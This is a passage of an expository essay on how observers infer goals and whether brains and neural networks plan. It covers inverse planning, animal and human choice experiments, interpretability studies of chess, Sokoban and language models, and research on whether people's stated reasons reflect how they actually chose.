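$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions},\text{surroundings})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal},\text{surroundings})\;P(\text{goal}\mid\text{surroundings})$$

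The last term is the prior, how likely the observer thought each goal was before seeing anything. The term before it comes from imagining a planner with that goal. Baker and colleagues assume that each step carries a penalty until the planner reaches the goal, and that the planner usually, but not always, takes the option with the lower penalty. A number $\beta$ sets how reliably it does so.

Suppose an observer sees the traveller leave home on a Saturday and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance she is going to the station and a 60 per cent chance she is going to the library. A long wall with a gate stands between her and both places.

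| Destination | Walk round the wall | Walk through the gate | Chance of going round if $\beta = 0.2$ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$ |
| Library | 25 minutes | 15 minutes | $1/(1+e^{2}) = 0.12$ |

She goes round the wall. The probability that she is going to the station rises to

$$\frac{0.4\times0.73}{0.4\times0.73+0.6\times0.12}\approx 0.80$$

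If the gate had been locked, she would have gone round the wall on the way to either place, and the observer would have learned nothing from her route. The inference depends on the options she passed up, and just as much on the assumption that she is roughly rational. If the observer took her for the anti-rational traveller and set $\beta$ to −0.2, the same walk would imply only a 17 per cent chance that she was going to the station.

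The road forks past the wall, and she turns towards the library. Suppose she takes the correct fork for her destination nine times in ten. If her goal cannot have changed since she set out, the chance that she is going to the library is now 69 per cent. If there was a one in four chance that she changed her mind on the way, the chance that she is going to the library is 83 per cent.

Baker and colleagues compared several versions of this calculation with the judgements of people watching a dot move through simple mazes. In the first experiment, people judged where the dot was heading while it was still on its way. In the second, they saw more of its path and judged where it had been heading at an earlier point. In the third, they saw it reach its goal one or more times and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and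 people's average answers. The last column gives the same correlation for a much simpler rule, that the dot is probably heading for whatever it has just moved towards.

| Experiment | People | One fixed goal | Goal may change | Goal may include a stop on the way | Latest movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present goal | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
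| Route from a new start | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The simple rule does nearly as well as inverse planning in the first two experiments, because a dot on its way somewhere has usually just moved towards it. The two differ when the dot has gone round a wall with a gap in it and its latest steps would suit either of two goals. The goals are then about equally likely under the simple rule, but people thought one nearly twice as likely as the other, because a dot heading for the less likely goal could have gone through the gap. They were evidently using the whole path and the shortcut the dot didn't take.

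No single version of inverse planning performed best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen in a given setting, and they calculate that an ideal learner would have made the same choice as people in each experiment. This explanation is plausible, but a theory with several versions has more chances to fit the data.

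The participants had been told that the dots were intelligent aliens, so the experiments show how people infer the goal of something they already regard as an agent. They do not show how people decide that something is an agent. Baker and colleagues propose extending the method by letting the observer compare goal-based explanations with explanations suited to inanimate objects, much as Orseau and colleagues do with agents and devices.

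Inverse planning is a theory of how observers attribute goals. The dots had no goals, since the experimenters drew their paths, and the theory's correlation of 0.97 with people's judgements would be just as impressive if those judgements were always wrong. The theory also explains why agreement between observers is weaker evidence of a real goal than it seems. Two people who are both sure that the traveller is going to the station may be applying the same assumption to the same walk.

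### Agents as core knowledge

The AI researcher François Chollet includes "agentness" and goal-directedness among the few kinds of knowledge he thinks people are born with. He takes this idea of core knowledge from developmental psychologists, particularly Elizabeth Spelke. On this view, infants are prepared to divide the world into inanimate objects and agents, and to expect agents to pursue goals efficiently. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet used his list of core knowledge to design the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test in which a person or a program has to work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Some puzzles are easier for someone who sees a line of squares as heading for a target by the shortest path. Chollet wanted the test to be fair. If everyone who takes it may rely on the same basic knowledge, their scores should depend more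 on how well they handle something new.

This is a reasonable way to compare machines with people, but it cannot show that intelligence in general needs the concept of an agent, because people who had that concept wrote the puzzles for others who had it.

The infant studies don't settle whether the concept is innate either. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports that infants can infer the goal of a reach before they have any experience of reaching themselves. That counts against the idea that they learn about goals only from their own actions. They could still learn by watching, since a five-month-old has seen many hands pick things up. Learning from bare hands would easily explain why a metallic glove makes a difference, which would be rather surprising if infants were born expecting any efficient mover to be an agent.

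### The debunking argument

A debunking argument is meant to undermine a belief by explaining why people would hold it even if it were false. In the case of goals, the argument is that human minds produce the impression of goals so readily that people would have it even in a world without goals. If that is right, the impression is not evidence that goals exist.

People often see agents where there are none. Thirty-three of Heider and Simmel's 34 students saw pieces of cardboard as living things. People once believed that the wind was angry, and they plead with cars that won't start. *The social brain* describes how easily people attribute intentions to a shapeless object if it seems to move in response to what they do or say. A machine that answers in sentences must trigger this tendency even more strongly.

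A concept can come from the mind and still describe the world. If infants are born expecting solid objects not to pass through one another, that does not make solidity an illusion. The debunker has to show that people would have come to see agents even if nothing had ever pursued a goal. Evolution makes this doubtful, because a readiness to see agents uses time and energy, and natural selection would presumably have favoured it only if it helped people deal with the animals and other people around them.

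Selection would even explain most of the false alarms. Suppose that one in 50 rustles in the grass is a lion, and that ignoring a lion is 500 times as harmful as running away. Running is then the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above one in 500, so a sensible person runs every time, despite being wrong 49 times out of 50. The habit still exists only because there are lions. A similar reply works if infants learn the concept by watching people, with learning in place of selection.

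The evolutionary argument supports goals as Dennett understands them, without showing whether there is a planner inside. Someone running from a lion needs to expect that it will follow her round a tree, but she gains nothing more from being right about why. Selection would favour the same expectation whether the lion compared possible routes or just kept its prey in the centre of its view. The argument also applies only to the sorts of thing our ancestors had to deal with, so it does not guarantee that attributing goals to companies or computer programs works.

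### Telling a useful concept from an imposed one

If people merely impose the concept of an agent, it should make little difference to them whether the thing they are watching really pursues a goal. The evidence is mixed. Woodward's infants responded to hands but not to rods, which fits the view that the concept tracks something real. Adults who credited randomly moving stick figures with more intention than triangles were responding to shape, which fits the view that people impose the concept. The gloved hand fits neither view well. The infants missed its goal even though it really was reaching for the toy, and a mind that imposed agents on everything would have seen one there too.

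Over thousands of years, people stopped applying folk psychology to the wind and the moon, where it gave poor predictions, but kept applying it to people and animals, where it gives good ones. Churchland took this retreat as a sign of failure, but it counts in favour of the concept of agency. It is what one would expect if people revise the concept in response to evidence, even if slowly.

A direct test would measure how accurately people predict behaviour. An experimenter could record animals, drifting leaves, storms and robots with known programs, stop each recording, change something in the surroundings, and ask people what will happen next. The experimenter would then compare their accuracy with that of a statistical rule based only on how each thing has moved before. If goals are real patterns, people who think in terms of goals should beat the rule for the animals and for any robot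 built to reach a target, but not for the leaves and the storms. If the concept is only a habit of the human mind, it should give them no special advantage with the animals. The third experiment by Baker and colleagues partly follows this design, since people had to predict a route from a new starting point. But it could measure only whether they agreed with the model, because there was no true route to compare their predictions with.

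Even a clear success would leave open the possibility that people's picture of one another as planners is reliable about where the traveller will go but mistaken about how she decides. Baker and colleagues suggest that people's model of action may be like their intuitive physics, which is simpler than the world it describes. Michael McCloskey and colleagues found in 1980 that many students expected a ball shot out of a curved tube to keep curving, although it travels straight. The same students could no doubt catch a ball. Finding out whether people are similarly mistaken about planning would mean comparing their picture of the traveller with the processes in her brain that produce the walk.

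## Do brains and neural networks contain planning?

Psychologists have mostly had to infer the processes behind human and animal behaviour from choices made in carefully designed experiments. In an artificial neural network, researchers can read and change any internal number.

### What would count as planning inside a system

Suppose a neuroscientist could record everything in the traveller's brain as she leaves home. To conclude that she plans in the narrow sense, he would need to find three things:

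- Activity that represents future states, such as meeting the barrier or standing on the platform.
- A comparison of alternatives, in which her brain represents both routes and how good each one looks affects which she takes.
- A choice that depends on these representations. If he could make her brain represent the short route as closed, she should take the long one.

The traveller with the card only has to match the present situation to a line on it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar standard, under which a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those plans when it acts.

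Information about the future in a system's internal state is, by itself, weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Many of its future outputs could be predicted from its internal state, but the task needs no planning. A system may also carry information that it never uses. Experimenters therefore have to alter the representation and check how behaviour changes. The change has to be specific, because almost any damage makes a brain or a network perform worse. The evidence is most convincing when the altered system competently does something else.

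### Rats that stop pressing

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a test of whether a rat acts for the sake of an outcome. In the usual version, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters let it eat the pellets and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing delivers nothing, so the rat cannot learn there that pressing now brings something unpleasant. Rats with moderate training still press less. If rewards had only strengthened a habit of pressing, the rats would press as before, so they must combine what they know about the lever with what they have since learned about the pellets.

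This experiment is called outcome devaluation, and its result depends on training. Adams found that rats with much more practice kept pressing. In the mid-2000s, Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine damaged different parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Rats with damage to the inner part kept pressing for devalued food even when they would normally have stopped. Rats with damage to the outer part stayed sensitive to the food's value even after enough training to form a habit. The same rat can evidently act by planning or by habit, using partly different brain tissue for each.

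Habits are harder to produce in people in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance between Goals and Habits* (Sanne de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to create them through extra training. But outcome devaluation tests only a modest kind of planning. The rat has to represent what one action leads to, but it could reject that action without comparing it with alternatives or looking further ahead.

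### Two steps and a rare event

In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011), Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a task in which planning takes two steps. A person chooses between a left and a right symbol. The left one leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and the right one does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and their chances of paying out drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

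After a rare transition, a planner and a creature of habit should do different things:

| What happened last time | Creature of habit | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | Repeats the first choice | Repeats the first choice |
| Usual screen, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare screen, reward | Repeats the first choice | Switches |
| Rare screen, no reward | Switches | Repeats the first choice |

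These are tendencies, since earlier trials matter too. The planner values a first choice $a$ by what it is likely to lead to:

$$Q_{\text{plan}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,\max_{b}Q(s,b)$$

where $s$ is a screen and $Q(s,b)$ is the estimated payoff of symbol $b$ on that screen. Suppose she thinks the best pink symbol pays 60 per cent of the time and the best blue one 50 per cent. The left symbol is then worth $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.5=0.57$ and the right one 0.53, so she chooses left. By chance she lands on the blue screen and wins, and raises her estimate for blue to 70 per cent. Left is now worth 0.63 and right 0.67, so she should choose right next time, although left has just led to a win.

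Daw and colleagues found both patterns in people's choices. They modelled each person's choices with a mixture, $w\,Q_{\text{plan}}+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{habit}}$. Activity in the striatum reflected both parts. Other researchers later treated $w$ as a measure of how much someone plans.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020), in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task*, cast doubt on this use. They presented the task through a story that explained each of its features, including the rare transitions. With these clearer instructions, people behaved almost entirely like planners. Feher da Silva and Hare also showed that someone who plans well but misunderstands the task can appear to act partly from habit. Some of the apparent habit in earlier experiments was therefore probably planning with a wrong model of the task.

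Researchers can also mistake a habit for planning. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that an animal with enough practice could pass for a planner by learning a rule such as "after a win on the blue screen, choose right". Like the traveller's card, the rule gives the planner's answer as long as the transitions stay the same. An experimenter could change the transitions to reveal that the animal is following a rule.

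### Looking down both corridors

Brain recordings might distinguish such a rule from a plan. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when it is in a particular place. Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point*, recorded these cells in rats that had paused where a maze divides. The activity represented places ahead of the animal, first down one arm and then down the other. This is close to what the neuroscientist hoped to find in the traveller, since it represents alternatives that the rat has not yet taken.

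It is less clear whether these sequences guide the choice. Anna Gillespie and colleagues (2021) studied the replay of routes in the hippocampus while rats searched for food in a maze with several arms. The replayed routes reflected past experience and did not predict where the rats would go next, so replay may help to preserve memories. However, Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody (2017), in *Dorsal Hippocampus Contributes to Model-Based Planning*, trained rats on a version of the two-step task and found that temporarily silencing the hippocampus made their choices less like those of a planner.

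Silencing a brain region shows that planning needs it, but not what the region contributes. Nobody has changed a rat's representation of where food is from the left arm of a maze to the right arm, then watched the rat head competently to the right. Experiments on neural networks can come much closer to this.

### How far people look ahead, and over what map

Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, used a game simple enough to model but hard enough to reward deep thought. Two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows by nine columns. The researchers modelled a player as searching through possible moves and replies, starting with the most promising. The model scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row, abandons weak lines of play and sometimes overlooks a feature. It was fitted to people's moves,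 but it also predicted how long they took and where they looked. Stronger players searched more deeply, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app.

The planning depths are inferred from a model that assumes search, but a table of good moves alone would not obviously explain the response times and eye movements. Stronger players were also better at memorising and reconstructing board features, so expertise improved their perception of the board as well as how far ahead they planned.

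Mark Ho and colleagues (2022), in *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, asked what people's plans leave out. A person saw a maze containing several obstacles and had to get from a start to a goal. Ho and colleagues proposed that people plan over a simplified map $c$ containing only some of the obstacles, chosen to maximise

$$V(c)=U(\pi_c)-C(c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the route that looks best on the simplified map, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that route does in the real maze, and $C(c)$ is the effort of keeping the map in mind. If the traveller leaves the barrier off her map, she walks for 50 minutes instead of 30, so she should include it even if remembering it takes as much effort as walking an extra minute. Including roadworks on a street she would never use wouldn't shorten her walk, so she should leave them off. In the experiments, people were more aware of obstacles that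 belonged on the best simplified map, and remembered them better.

Each side of the main argument can use this result. People do seem to compare routes on an internal map, as the planning model requires. But much of the difficulty lies in making the map. With ten obstacles there are 1,024 possible simplified maps, and finding the best route on each would take more effort than planning with the complete map. A quicker process, presumably learned habits of attention, must choose what goes on the map. The same doubt arose about the General Problem Solver.

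### Chess in a single pass

Chess programs traditionally choose a move by searching through possible moves, replies and further moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play without this search. They used the chess program Stockfish to evaluate positions from ten million games, then trained the network to reproduce the evaluations directly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the result as grandmaster-level strength without search.

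The chess network built by Ruoss and colleagues appears at first to play from stored rules. It could have learned an enormous collection of rules of thumb, though not a literal list of moves, since they themselves call memorisation futile in chess. But training might also have produced something like a search program inside the network. "Without search" means only that nobody wrote such a program to run alongside it.

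In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, whose network they describe as similar in design and strength to the one Ruoss and colleagues trained. Leela normally combines its network with an explicit search, but they studied the network alone. The network has 15 layers, each of which computes a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each square of the board, and it outputs a probability for every legal move. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

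In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activity on h4 should matter before the knight has moved. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into Leela as it processed the original. Copying those for the destination of White's second move reduced the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88 in one of the middle layers, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the destination of White's first move, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55.

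They also found a component that often carries information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero could reduce the probability of the correct move from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. They then trained a probe, a simple program that reads information out of activations. It identified White's second move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when they applied the method to an untrained network.

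So Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reported evidence that it does consider several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though both abilities depended heavily on the position it was given.

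### A solved puzzle and the wrong move

A network's look-ahead can also find the right move without determining the move it plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final output step to its earlier layers to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, including simple checkmates, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the last layers replaced it.

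The look-ahead in these cases seemed normal. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, the future moves were still present and still affected the output. But 87 per cent of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had solved before.

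Leela's network learns to match the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93 per cent of the weight on average, so the network was not trained to give the wrong answers. They suggest that its preference for safety is sensible in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it does harm. This is a serious difficulty for predicting a system's behaviour by finding its planner, because someone who knew only that Leela looked ahead correctly would have wrongly predicted its move in every one of these puzzles.

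### The long way round a warehouse

Bush and colleagues found the fullest evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in world model or search procedure.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the network's activations for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When drawn on the board, the probes' predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network seemed to start with an obvious but blocked route and then replace it with a longer one. When the researchers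 made the player wait five moves before acting, the paths became more accurate.

Next they altered the network's plan in 200 levels that each had a short and a long path to the solution. The network normally took the short path. They changed its activations to represent squares on the short path as ones the player would never step on, and to steer the player towards the first step of the long path. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long path and solved the puzzle in 98.8 per cent of attempts. Changes of similar size in random directions worked 27.8 per cent of the time. When the choice was between two ways to push a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

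This is almost exactly the experiment that the neuroscientist wanted to perform on the traveller. The network followed a different plan to the same goal rather than just performing worse. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from selected examples. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) helps to fill this gap by explaining part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of that network's connections encode how each move changes a position, and so form part of a learned world model. Its activity also marks obstacles with negative values. When a path meets an obstacle, these values spread back along the path, erasing the last few steps and allowing an alternative to form. The network therefore uses part of a world model to plan, whereas the theorem about competent agents could show only that such a model must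 be recoverable from behaviour.

Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well. These networks represent each square of the grid separately and process the grid several times before every move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in another simple game, but left open whether any ordinary network would learn to plan in any environment.

### Rhymes before the end of the line

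Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. When they inserted "green" after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

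That is good evidence of planning in these poems, because the words before the rhyme adapted to the new target. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also studied the model through a simpler replacement that imitates it imperfectly. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Three studies from 2026 tested openly available models and seem to disagree. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reported planning in all 23 models they tested and called it universal. They changed activations at the end of the first line so that the model rhymed with, say, "pain" instead of "sick". They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete the second line. It chose a word with the new rhyme about as often as it had chosen the original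 rhyme without the change, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading to the new rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen were more cautious, counting a model as planning only if it represents a later word in advance and that representation both causes the word and affects what comes before it. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", the model has to have already selected "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internal activity they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. In couplets, altering the rhyme at the end of the first line often changed the last word of the second line in the larger models. But the rewritten second line made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original second line did. These models seem to start the second line with little information about its last word, and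 to retrieve the rhyme from the first line when they are near the end.

Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026) helps to explain the difference. In the larger models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in 63 per cent of samples. The others, including one with 70 billion parameters, continued to rely on the word they had to rhyme with.

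Maar and colleagues could steer every model at that rhyme word, but only a few at the line break. Steering at the rhyme word may change the model's record of the task rather than a plan for carrying it out. A poet who misremembers "sick" as "pain" will end her next line differently whether or not she planned it. Having the model finish the line without its first half is a better test, but a model could pass it by preparing only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of this in their largest model, which sometimes represented "night" just before writing "in the night". The disagreement is therefore partly about how far ahead a model must prepare its words for that to count as planning.

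These models usually do not plan far ahead. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui predicted the token eight places ahead no better from a model's activations than from overall word frequency. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that a probe on models' written reasoning had the next two tokens among its top five predictions more than half the time, but did well at longer range only on tasks with a regular pattern. According to *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), the planning signal fades quickly with distance but strengthens as a model writes more, so the text already written may partly serve as a plan.

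Hanna and Ameisen offer a plausible reason for the short range. During ordinary training, a model predicts the next word of an existing text and then receives the correct one, whatever it predicted, so it is penalized very little for preparing a sentence badly. Training that rewards a model for complete answers should create more pressure to plan. All three studies of rhyme also found stronger signs of planning in larger models, and the biggest commercial systems are probably far larger than any model in those studies.

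### The same puzzle in strange words

Another way to look for planning is to change the words of a problem but keep its structure. PlanBench, a set of planning tests, includes puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. A disguised version replaces "pick up" with "attack", "stack" with "overcome", and other terms in the same way. This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, because it uses only the stated rules.

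In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati gave language models plain and disguised versions of the puzzles. The best ordinary model solved about 63 per cent of the plain puzzles and almost none of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, solved 98 per cent of the plain puzzles and 53 per cent of the disguised ones. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025), Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp used harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many of the plain problems as a strong conventional planner. Every language model they tested still did worse on the disguised problems, though the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores indicate a trend rather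 than the limit of current models.

The early models' collapse is good evidence that they relied on familiar wording. Success is harder to interpret, since a reasoning model can try steps, detect mistakes and start again in its own text. A high score therefore suggests that the whole process searches for a plan, but gives little evidence of whether the network looks ahead within a single step of computation.

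### One mechanism or several

The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* compares the study of agency with early research on vision. Engineers built separate tools for tasks such as finding edges and judging shape from shading, expecting to combine them into a machine that could see, but for decades the results were brittle. The essay argues that combining modules for perception, planning and action will not produce an animal's purposeful behaviour either. The harder problem may be how competing objectives work together, as they must in a mouse that raids a pantry day after day.

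Planning in neural networks seems to consist of separate abilities. Maar and colleagues found that, in one model, the components that carry a rhyme forward contribute little when the model prepares the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models have "piecemeal planning abilities" because they first learn to plan in situations where planning is common and useful. This resembles the view that people learn long-term planning from one another as a set of separate habits, although networks learn from text rather than from being around people.

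The mechanisms do have some features in common. In the language models, activity representing a target affects the steps towards it, and in Sokoban, paths grow backwards from the targets. Cruz found that Leela uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances. These resemblances may exist because the task allows few good solutions, just as wings evolved separately in birds, bats and insects under the same aerodynamic constraints. If so, planning would be a real and fairly simple process that different mechanisms carry out. This would fit Kosoy's expectation of a simple general theory better than the claim that every intelligent system shares one central planner.

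If a system plans only some of the time, planning explains only some of its behaviour. Jenner and colleagues selected about one in 40 puzzles because look-ahead was especially likely in them, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. For any particular choice, we can ask whether it would have been different without look-ahead. Leela's choice would have been different in many of those puzzles, as would the Sokoban player's on its way to the far side of the grid. A routine opening move would probably have been the same, as would most of the traveller's steps on an ordinary morning.

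Even when success depends on planning, the planning may depend on habits to direct it. Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela with its usual explicit search, in which the network guides which moves are examined first. With enough search, the engine found the sacrifices that the network alone had rejected, but the last layer's bias towards safety slowed it down. The same layer helped the search on puzzles that the network had already solved alone.

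## What stated plans and reasons reveal about how a choice was made

The usual way to find out how a traveller chose her route is to ask her, since nobody can yet rewrite a plan in her brain as Bush and colleagues did in a network that plays Sokoban. Suppose she answers, "I went the long way because the short one is closed, and I'll do the same tomorrow." Her answer may report what caused her choice. It may also commit her to tomorrow's route or explain to her colleagues why she was late. An answer can do one of these things well and another badly, so each needs its own evidence.

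### A shadow of the inner state

Paul Churchland illustrated how little of a person's inner state gets into words by imagining a future neuroscience that describes thinking as the movement of shapes in a space of four or five dimensions. In this account, the brain's language areas produce a one-dimensional projection of one of these shapes, which is a sentence the person would confidently assert. The sentence carries much less information than the shape contains. Similarly, a tin can casts a round or rectangular shadow depending on the light, and neither shadow is enough to identify the can.

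Dennett argues that words make beliefs look more definite than they are. For example, two people may both say "I'm walking today" even though one nearly took the bus and the other never considered it.

Churchland invented this neuroscience to show what might replace folk psychology, so his image of a shadow is not evidence about real brains. The image is also fairly generous to speakers, because it implies that what they say depends on their brain state, as a shadow depends on the object that casts it. But some psychologists have argued that people often explain their own choices by making the same guess they would make about a stranger's.

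### Reasons for choosing identical stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the interviewers suggested that position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

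In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to answer questions such as naming a detergent, where the expected answer was "Tide". Across eight such tests, memorising a related pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

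People also credit things that had no effect. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they usually found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had already found didn't help. Everyone in this group credited the twirling and said the swinging cord had not helped.

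Nisbett and Wilson conclude that when people explain a choice, they judge what would plausibly cause it, without consulting any memory of how they made it. As evidence, they point out that people who had only read a description of an experiment made much the same mistakes as those who had taken part. A driver who says she stopped because the light changed is still right, since the plausible cause is the real one.

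It is hard to show that any one person in the word experiment was mistaken. If memorising the pair raises the frequency of "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of those who give that answer would have given it anyway. The student who says she chose Tide because her mother washes with it may be one of them. Nisbett and Wilson accept this difficulty, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

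*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that sceptics about introspection reviewed earlier research selectively and had not ruled out participants responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes. A shopper might accurately describe feeling each pair and liking the last one best, without knowing that its position made her like it. This is a fair defence of her honesty and perhaps of her introspection, but she still cannot report the effect of position, which anyone would need to know to predict what she will do when the shop rearranges its display.

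### The wrong photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to show that a particular person's explanation was false. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

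Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches, or 13 per cent, at the time. Including those they picked out afterwards, the total was no more than 26 per cent. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed somewhat more, but how alike the pairs looked made no overall difference. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent thought they would have noticed such a switch.

People shown the wrong photograph explained choosing it with as much detail, emotion and confidence as they explained their real choices. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Psychologists call this confabulation, giving a false account that one sincerely believes. Other explanations fitted only the photograph they had actually chosen, so some trace of the real choice survived.

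Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice a switch "choice blindness". It extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a similar trick with jam and tea, in which people detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the switch was from cinnamon-apple jam to bitter grapefruit.

Recent work suggests that some people notice the switch but don't report it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 64 people chose between pictures on a computer, which sometimes displayed the rejected picture as their choice. Participants did not report all the switches they had noticed, and their pupils widened on switched trials whether or not they reported the switch. Because pupils respond to surprise, the researchers conclude that people detected the switches. But the brain might register a mismatch without the person being aware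 of it, and in the first experiment only 11 people had data for switches they didn't identify either at the time or later. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people report more switches when the experimenter seems less reliable. When the experimenter seems competent, people may well doubt their own memory or be too polite to object.

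This means people notice the switch more often than the 2005 figures suggest, but it hardly makes their explanations more trustworthy, because someone who notices the switch and still explains the choice is also giving a reason that did not cause it.

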